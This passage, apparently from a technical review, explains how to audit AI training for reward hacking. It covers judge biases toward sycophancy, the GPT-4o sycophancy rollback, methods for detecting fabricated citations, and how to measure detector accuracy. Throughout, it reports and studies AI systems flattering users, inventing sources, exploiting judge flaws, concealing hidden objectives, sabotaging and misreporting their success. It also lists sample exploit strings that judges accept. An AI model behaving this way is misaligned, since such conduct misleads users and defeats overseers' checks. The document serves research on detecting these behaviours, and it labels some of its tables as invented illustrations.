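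Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias to the people who compared the responses. Consider pairs with one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, agreeing responses get the higher average reward when the average log-odds that people prefer agreement is positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when people usually prefer agreement. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is negative.

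To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic agreement, researchers took many factual questions in which the user had made or defended a mistake. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. With best-of-N selection, sampling more responses made the selected response more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers had instructed a model to agree or disagree, the responses may differ from those a policy produces in training.

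They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. This change is a penalty on responses that endorse a false belief, and in the one-point example it is exactly one point. Applying the penalty requires an agreement detector that still works when a policy is trained against it, and the single-response detectors above are not that reliable.

### The GPT-4o rollback

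Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer a response that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on those ratings, and withdrew it within days.

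OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

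The update had passed the checks OpenAI relied on most. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable results over the testers' concerns and launched the update.

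A trial that asks users what they like can't detect this exploit, because the exploit produces responses that users like. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published during the rollback, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The later account adds that the ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, so the case fits Shapira and colleagues' theory but doesn't prove which change was responsible.

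Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. A stance-flip test would have been useful too, but it might not have caught all the sycophancy, since a model can encourage someone's anger without changing its position on any question.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

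A stance-flip test may count some sensible responses to information as sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) argue that models give in to users for much the same reason they accept a correction from a textbook. They took questions that two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) answered correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. Models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

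Models also gave in about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This counts against the idea that they were seeking the user's approval in the moment. Training on people's approval could still have produced the habit, which could persist whoever is reading. Approval may also explain part of the effect, because an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

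Shapira and colleagues also looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two small open models and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

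The trade-off also appears between current models, with Opus 5 harder to mislead than Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. The 78% includes right suggestions, so it isn't a rate of sycophancy. But even if Sonnet 5 accepted every right suggestion, it also accepted 56% of the wrong ones. That is far above the 5% to 17.5% that Jiang and colleagues found for closed models on everyday advice, so no single figure describes how sycophantic 2026 models are.

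How far a policy should move its answer depends on how sure it was and how informative the user's claim is. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the claim equal the odds before multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the user would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose users are four times as likely to say "300 bones" if that is the right number. A policy that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of 206 should still favour it by about 25 to 1, so changing its answer would be a mistake. If it starts at 60 to 40, the same claim justifies a change. This is another reason to test questions with stable neutral answers and to report the rest separately.

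Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. An audit of a judge should label whether the change was supported separately from whether the new answer is true, because a false answer is still false even if the user's evidence was convincing. The rater first records what support, if any, the user offered, then fills in both labels.

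| What the user offered | What the policy did | Was the change warranted? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's 300" | Changed from 206 to 300 | No | No |
| "I think it's 206" | Changed from 212 to 206 | No, if it had been sure of 212 | Yes |
| A convincing but mistaken textbook extract | Changed from 206 to 300 | Yes | No |
| A reliable source for 206 | Kept to 212 | It should have changed | No |

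The first row is the clearest exploit if the judge rewards it. The second does no harm on this question, but it shows that the policy would probably follow a wrong suggestion too. The third is a false answer that the judge should mark down, but training the policy to ignore such evidence would also teach it to ignore good evidence. The fourth helps detect fixes that reduce sycophancy by making the policy too resistant to changing its answers. For advice and opinions, the last column stays empty, and the label depends on whether the user gave a reason that should have changed the answer.

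## Checking citations for existence and for support

Neither a reference answer nor a stance-flip test will reveal an invented citation in an otherwise correct answer. In Akter and colleagues' test, comparing judge scores with human scores caught 71.4% of fabricated citations, but that method needs raters who look up the sources. An auditor can check citations directly by asking whether the cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim. The second check is needed because many citations are to real works that don't support the claim.

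### Whether citations raise a judge's score

A policy gains from inventing sources only if the judge gives credit for them. Authority bias is the tendency to rate an answer higher because it appeals to an authority, even if that authority does not exist or does not agree with the answer.

Language-model judges can be lenient about factual errors, which makes this bias plausible. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed one important fact in each of a model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with another model's. The first model's score fell by 13%. Rewriting the same responses in a sarcastic tone, with an instruction to keep the facts, cut the score by 96%. Part of that leniency may be fair, since a long response with one wrong sentence can still be mostly useful. The test also did not involve citations.

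An auditor can measure a judge's authority bias by scoring three versions of the same answer: one without a citation, one with a real citation that supports the claim, and one with an invented citation of the same length and style. Suppose the average scores are 6.8, 7.4 and 7.4. The judge then adds 0.6 points for a citation whether it is real or invented, so training a policy on those scores would not favor real sources.

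### Are fake citations reward hacking?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training makes models invent sources. Naboulsi published the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model, to avoid choosing the hypothesis after seeing the results. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Each subject had 100 questions with well-known sources, 100 with real but rarely cited sources, and 100 that no real source answers.

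The twelve open models came from three families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), after DPO and after the final stage of training. Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The models produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations.

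The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After any later training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer raised the trained models' rate to only about 45%, so the request for citations had an effect beyond length. Training also raised the rate on questions with obscure sources, from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage.

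Part of that rise occurred because base models seldom cite anything, so they have fewer chances to invent a source. Only 5% to 21% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high both after DPO and at the end. Most of the increase therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers and no judge's scores, before the models trained on preferences.

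Naboulsi's main prediction also failed. A model can seldom recall an obscure source, so it has to admit this or invent something. If training rewards answers that look well supported, invention should grow fastest on questions with obscure sources. It grew at about the same rate as on questions with well-known sources. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in odds per stage, was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93.

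The larger sample also changed the result for base models. The first three base models invented fewer sources when asked for citations, but the rate of invented sources for the Qwen2.5-72B base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Trained models still invented more when asked.

Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven", and the results don't justify a stronger answer. A model that obeys a request for two citations without knowing two relevant works will invent them, even if no judge has ever rewarded it for that. To tell whether obedience or reward hacking causes the invented citations, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with a reward that checks sources and once with a reward that only counts them.

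To test what a careless judge might reward, Naboulsi trained a simple model to choose between answers using only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. It preferred the final OLMo-2 model's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of all pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the simple model rewards quantity and not plausible detail. However, 856 of the 904 pairs with equal counts were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the simple model chose the final model's answer 38 times, so plausible detail may also matter.

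The simple model also seems to have been trained on labels for which model wrote each answer, rather than on anyone's preferences. If so, the experiment shows that citations distinguish trained models' answers from base models' answers, but it doesn't show that real judges reward citations.

### Looking up a reference

Checking a citation takes six steps.

1. Extract the authors, title, year, venue and any identifier from the reference, along with the claim it is meant to support.
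2. Search several databases, then the web.
3. Compare the title, authors, venue and year with the closest match.
4. Label the reference as real, real with errors in its details, invented, or impossible to settle.
5. Open the source.
6. Decide whether it supports the claim.

Most automated checkers begin with the title, and they have to tolerate typing errors. A common measure of similarity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(n_1, n_2)}$$

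where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the titles. Two large surveys of published papers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, and Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, both set the limit for a match at 0.9.

Suppose a response claims that training with human feedback makes a model's answers more accurate, and cites "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023). The title and the authors are real, but these authors wrote a different paper.

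| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare titles | Exact match, $s = 1$ |
| Compare authors | No match: the authors are Wen, Zhong and colleagues |
| Compare years | 2024, not 2023 |
| Label the reference | Invented |
| Open the source | Accuracy barely improved, while people accepted more wrong answers |
| Test support | The source does not support the claim |

Correcting the authors and year would repair the reference but not the claim.

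Whether this reference counts as fabricated depends on the rule used. Xu and colleagues' automated checker compares only titles, so it would pass this reference. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as an error in a real reference, but a real title with another paper's authors as a fabrication, because no such work exists. When Sakai and colleagues find a similar paper, they call the reference invented if at least two key details don't match, such as the authors and the venue. This reference has the wrong authors, so Sakai and colleagues' verdict would depend on whether the year counts as the second detail.

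Title matching can also reject a real work. Xu and colleagues found a published reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. Their searches returned nothing until somebody located a paper by the same authors, at the same venue, with a much longer title that spells out the abbreviations. The reference gets the title wrong but cites a real paper. A false title can also pass if it differs only slightly from a real one. Changing "Mislead" to "Misread" in the example above alters one character out of 48, so the similarity is 0.98 and the title passes.

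### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. Sakai and colleagues searched for references from 17,842 papers at language-processing conferences. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 of them contained an invented reference. Errors in reading the PDF files caused many of the false alarms. Papers with more suspicious references were more likely to contain an invented one, from 5% of papers with one suspicious reference to 77% of those with four or more.

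Xu and colleagues had a similar experience with 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were faulty. Of the faulty ones, 603 were untraceable and 136 had errors in their details.

A search result doesn't prove that a paper exists. One untraceable paper appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited it, and its volume and page numbers didn't match the journal's records. The auditor should therefore look for the cited work itself or the publisher's listing of it.

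Web links need a different test, because real pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up every broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive held a copy and as invented if it didn't. They excluded pages that refused automated access, since most of those were live. A real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, so an auditor should treat that label as provisional.

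### Detection rates

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is the broadest comparison of citation checkers covered here. Its benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and others with one of 14 kinds of error, from dead identifiers to entirely invented papers. It compares 13 tools on 1,119 of the entries. The false-positive rate, the share of real references a tool wrongly flags, ranged from 0.043 to 0.702. The table shows six of the tools, plus one model with access to search.

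| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the digital object identifier (DOI) only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The tool with the lowest false-positive rate misses almost four-fifths of the faulty references because it checks only the DOI, a permanent identifier that many references lack. Database access helped GPT-5.1 find more faults but also led to more false positives, because the model tended to flag a reference after a single failed search.

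Kim and colleagues got much better results by running a rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That combination flagged 99.0% of faulty references and 3.7% of real ones. They developed the checker alongside the benchmark's list of errors, so they treat these results as an upper bound. Even with a 3.7% false-positive rate, many of the flags will be mistaken when invented references are rare.

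Xu and colleagues report far worse results. They asked 13 models with web search to judge 100 references, half valid and half invalid. On average, the models were right 38% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones.

Some models appear in both studies, so a difference in models can't explain this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates in *HALLMARK* would give 71% accuracy on an even mix of real and faulty references, but it scored 32% on Xu and colleagues' set. The references are one likely cause. *HALLMARK*'s real entries come mostly from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, so the models may remember many of them. Xu and colleagues' invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers. But difficult references should push accuracy towards 50%, not far below it. A score of 32% suggests a systematic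 problem, such as unusable replies being counted as errors, so it may not reflect how well the models can judge references.

Naboulsi's database lookup agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of 50 citations. It had three possible verdicts (real, fabricated and unverifiable) and couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one that its databases didn't cover. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but 88% of the sample was real, so a checker that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On a second sample of 150 with more fabrications, the full system caught 78% of them, and 78% of its "fabricated" verdicts were correct. One person wrote all the human labels.

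The language model also became stricter partway through the work. Its share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations barely changed. Naboulsi could not determine the cause of the rise. An auditor who uses such a checker over several weeks should regularly rerun it on a fixed set of known references.

The figures also depend on what counts as a hallucination. *HALLMARK* counts a real paper with the wrong venue as a hallucination, while Naboulsi counts it as real. Kim and colleagues found that which checker ranked first depended on how they scored inaccurate references to real works. An auditor should therefore report wrong details and invented works separately.

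A model's internal activations are another possible signal. Naboulsi trained a detector on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from new questions. A detector trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. An activation-based detector therefore needs labelled citations from the policy under audit, and its performance on larger models is unknown.

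### How often models invent references

The rate of invalid references depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to list 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for the worst model. Switching on web search made no consistent difference. Asking for a fixed number of papers probably encourages invention, because a model that can produce only six real references must invent the rest or return fewer than requested.

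Rates are lower when models choose what to cite. Rao and colleagues tested ten models and research agents and classed 3% to 13% of the links they cited as invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that was invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

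All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models released in late 2026 may do better. But the rate rose with GPT-5.1, which is a reason to measure it for a new model instead of assuming an improvement.

### Testing whether the source supports the claim

Checking only that a citation exists can give a policy a new way to raise its score. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links work and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three models, including GPT-5.1, which started at 16.0% and ended at 0.6%. But the tool doesn't read the page, so any working link passes. If a reward depends on the same test, a policy can earn it by citing real pages that have little to do with the claim.

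Liu and colleagues tested checks for existence and support together. They inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents with access to a free database of court opinions to find them. The table shows the share of each kind of error that the two strongest agents found. GPT-5 ran in the researchers' own system, while Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Inserted error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
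|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name attached to another case's citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Which agent is better depends on how much false alarms matter. GPT-5 found more errors of every kind, but only 41% of its flags were correct, compared with 76% for Opus. Opus therefore had the higher F1, 68.8% against 55.0%. Both were best at finding cases that don't exist and worse at finding errors that can only be detected by reading the opinion.

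Some failures came from missing information. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or page numbers. The database also lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those citations as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Opus flagged about 11%.

Access to the source doesn't solve the problem, however. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models a passage from a legal document and the text of the page or case it cited, then asked whether the source supported the claim. Verma created errors by replacing the correct source with a random case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the correct case. The table shows results for four of the 14 model configurations on court opinions.

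| Model | Random case flagged | Related case flagged | Wrong page flagged | Original citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

The models accepted wrong sources more often when those sources were closer to the right subject. Verma found that when the models missed a wrong page, they had usually relied on a shared topic instead of checking whether the page supported the claim. On legal briefs, the 14 configurations caught between 52% and 83% of wrong pages. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page raised detection on court opinions by 10 to 28 points, but also made them reject more sound citations.

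Some of the apparent misses may be correct judgments, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's expected labels 88% of the time on court opinions and 84% on briefs. That disagreement is too small to explain why most models missed 40% or more of the wrong pages in court opinions.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. A database can confirm that a paper exists, but checking support requires finding the relevant passage and judging what follows from it. Even when every detail of the reference is correct, the source may discuss the right subject but reach the opposite conclusion, or support only a weaker version of the claim.

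An auditor can automate part of this test by requiring the checker to copy the passage that supports the claim. A program searches the source for that exact passage, which catches invented quotations without relying on another model's judgment. A person or a separate model then reads the passage next to the claim and decides whether it supports all, part or none of the claim.

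## Measuring detection rates and deciding what to act on

False-positive rates vary widely among general detectors of reward hacking, as they do among citation checkers. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models about 5,000 responses and agent transcripts from public datasets and asked for the probability that each showed reward hacking. At a 50% threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the honest cases and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano gave high probabilities to both honest and dishonest cases, so a threshold that suits one detector can be useless for another.

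Overall accuracy also hides large differences between exploits. Gemini was right on 99.7% of cases involving changes to the code that computes the reward, but on only 67.4% of cases involving other interference with the test environment. The second group had only 43 cases, so the true figure could be from about 53% to 80%. The benchmark has no category for confident falsehoods or invented citations, and it covers sycophancy only in multiple-choice questions, so anyone who needs to find those exploits has to build a separate test.

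### Planting known exploits

1. Choose the exploit types to test and set at least one aside. Keep every example of that type out of the detector's prompt, its training data and the choice of threshold.
2. Write an honest response, then a copy that contains the exploit but has the same length, headings and bullets. In the bone example, changing two words was enough to turn the honest answer into a confident falsehood.
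3. Have the judge score both. Keep the pair only if the exploit scores at least as well as its honest partner, since otherwise it is an ordinary mistake that the judge already catches.
4. Shuffle the responses and run the detector on each one separately.
5. For each type, report recall and the false-positive rate (the share of honest partners flagged), with intervals.

Comparing each exploit with its honest partner shows whether the detector responds to the exploit or only to the topic and style. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses paired cases in the same way and reports misses and false alarms separately.

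Tuning also requires honest cases. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditor models to look for hidden behaviours in other models. With the first two rewards they tried, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations improved results, but Rosu and Wang still had to include models with no hidden behaviours to keep false positives low.

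The table shows invented results for 50 pairs of each type, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Exploit | Used in tuning | Exploits flagged | Honest partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident falsehood | Yes | 41, or 82% (69–90%) | 3, or 6% (2–16%) |
| Invented citation | Yes | 38, or 76% (63–86%) | 2, or 4% (1–13%) |
| Sycophantic agreement | No | 19, or 38% (26–52%) | 5, or 10% (4–21%) |

Recall across the three types combined is 65%. For exploits that nobody thought to plant, 38% is a better estimate, though it comes from only one type.

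A very small test can make a detection method look more accurate than it is. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-positive rate as high as 78%.

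### Planting a flaw in the judge

Planted responses test whether a detector recognizes a finished exploit. To test whether it notices a policy learning one, researchers can plant a flaw in the judge and train a policy on that judge's scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One judge gives a response its ordinary rubric score, and a second looks for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

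$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a specific structure. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the flaw.

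Because they recorded the clean score separately, they could date the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature were both above set thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common answer. The table compares those dates with the steps two detectors reported. One detector is an AI agent that compares responses from different stages of training and can run its own calculations, and the other is a monitor that judges each step separately.

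| Feature and task | Start of hacking | Agent's estimate | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Structure, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent was wrong by 20 steps on average, while the monitor missed half the runs. A response full of self-praise may just look odd by itself, but a steady rise in self-praise over hundreds of steps is much easier to recognize. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the flaw would have made good controls.

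Over the first 60 steps, Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how much more common each feature was in good responses than in bad ones. Models generally exploited features that tended to accompany good responses earlier than others, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Six runs are too few to be sure of this, but if the pattern holds more widely, models could exploit a judge's bias towards citations early, since good answers often contain citations.

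A general benchmark would not have revealed all the damage. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise flaw scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the flaw. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, with 10.5 against 8.5.

### A policy trained on descriptions of judge errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then used example responses and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the errors.

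The model also began exploiting the other five more often, although no example or reward had encouraged this. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model error, the model sometimes exploited that too. Models not trained on the documents did this much less. A policy trained on documents about judges' weaknesses may therefore exploit some that its own judge never rewarded, which is another reason to exclude some exploit types when tuning a detector.

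Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its training data and found the cause in 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth could only query the model, and after more than 70 hours it had not found the cause and had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The successful teams all found the planted documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. A real reward model's errors are unlikely to come with documents that explain them, so this part of the task may have been unrealistically easy. However, Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective, which made the audit harder than usual.

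In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Exploitation again spread to the held-out errors. It spread less when they trained only on high-scoring examples.

The audit results changed more. In 11.4% of samples in the original study, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed information about the errors. In the replication, this almost never worked after the model had learned to conceal its objective.

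### What planted flaws cannot show

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models in which Anthropic planted behaviours by training on either documents or example conversations. Before they were trained to conceal the behaviours, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. A detector that relies on confessions would have very different recall on the two groups, and neither figure would measure how well it detects behaviours that nobody planted.

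The detector that Wen and colleagues tried was better at catching deliberately planted flaws than learned ones. A test on planted flaws can therefore show that a detector is inadequate, but not that it will catch learned flaws. It also can't show how many other kinds of exploit exist.

### Which flaw to look for first

With limited time, an auditor might start with the flaw that the judge accepts most often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that this can be the wrong choice, because training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy also produces it. They define a pattern's exposure as

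$$E = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on it (the share it accepts). Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns, including a lone "{", the phrase "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured $f$ by submitting each string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, and $p$ by sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy for each set of problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges, with 256 responses per step for 300 steps.

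Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses naturally contained one of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% each. The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the most frequently produced pattern in only 2.

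They also ran six tests with just two added patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either acceptance or frequency. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six tests, and they had recorded the predictions before training.

All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the policy originally solved in only one or two of eight attempts. The training method compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same problem. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response, so it gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on an easy one. An auditor should therefore measure $p$ and $f$ on hard problems.

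These patterns are crude strings, and a rule that requires a final answer would catch them. Nobody has tested whether exposure predicts sycophancy, confident falsehoods or invented citations. The reasoning should still apply, because those exploits also have to occur and earn a reward before training can reinforce them. The auditor can estimate how often they occur with a stance-flip test, questions with trusted answers and a citation lookup. The rates in the table are invented, and each step has 256 responses.

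| Exploit | Share of responses, $p$ | Judge accepts, $f$ | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident falsehood | 10% | 15% | 3.8 |
| Invented citation | 3% | 80% | 6.1 |
| Sycophantic agreement | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The invented citation comes first, although it is neither the most common exploit nor the one the judge accepts most often.

We also need to compare a response's acceptance rate with the judge's average. If this judge accepts 40% of all responses, a falsehood it accepts 15% of the time does worse than average, so training should make it rarer despite its exposure of 3.8. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which would replace it. They were right in three of four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its average of 26%, and the pattern did not become common.

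Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

### How many flags are real

Suppose a detector with 72% recall and a 6% false-positive rate checks 10,000 responses. The recall is close to that of Akter and colleagues' full system on format-invariant exploits. The false-positive rate is an assumption, because their 450 test cases included no honest responses. If $p$ now stands for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, then

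$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

| Prevalence | Exploits flagged | Honest responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 144 of 200 | 588 of 9,800 | 20% |
| 17% | 1,224 of 1,700 | 498 of 8,300 | 71% |

The same detector is wrong about four in five of its flags when prevalence is 2%, but fewer than one in three when prevalence is 17%. A prevalence of 2% is realistic in at least one setting, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

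When exploits are rare, reducing false positives improves precision more than finding every exploit does. At 2% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision only to 25%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 2.2% would raise it to 40%. This makes it important to measure the false-positive rate well. In the planted test above, 3 flags among 50 honest partners gave an interval of 2% to 16%, or about 200 to 1,600 false flags here. With 18 flags among 300 honest responses, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 9%.

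A second detector can remove many of the false flags if its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same rates and checked only the 732 flagged responses, it would flag about 104 of the exploits and 35 of the honest responses, raising precision to 75%. But the two detectors together would find only 52% of all exploits, so this approach is better for collecting reliable examples than for getting a full count.

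### AI auditors and false alarms

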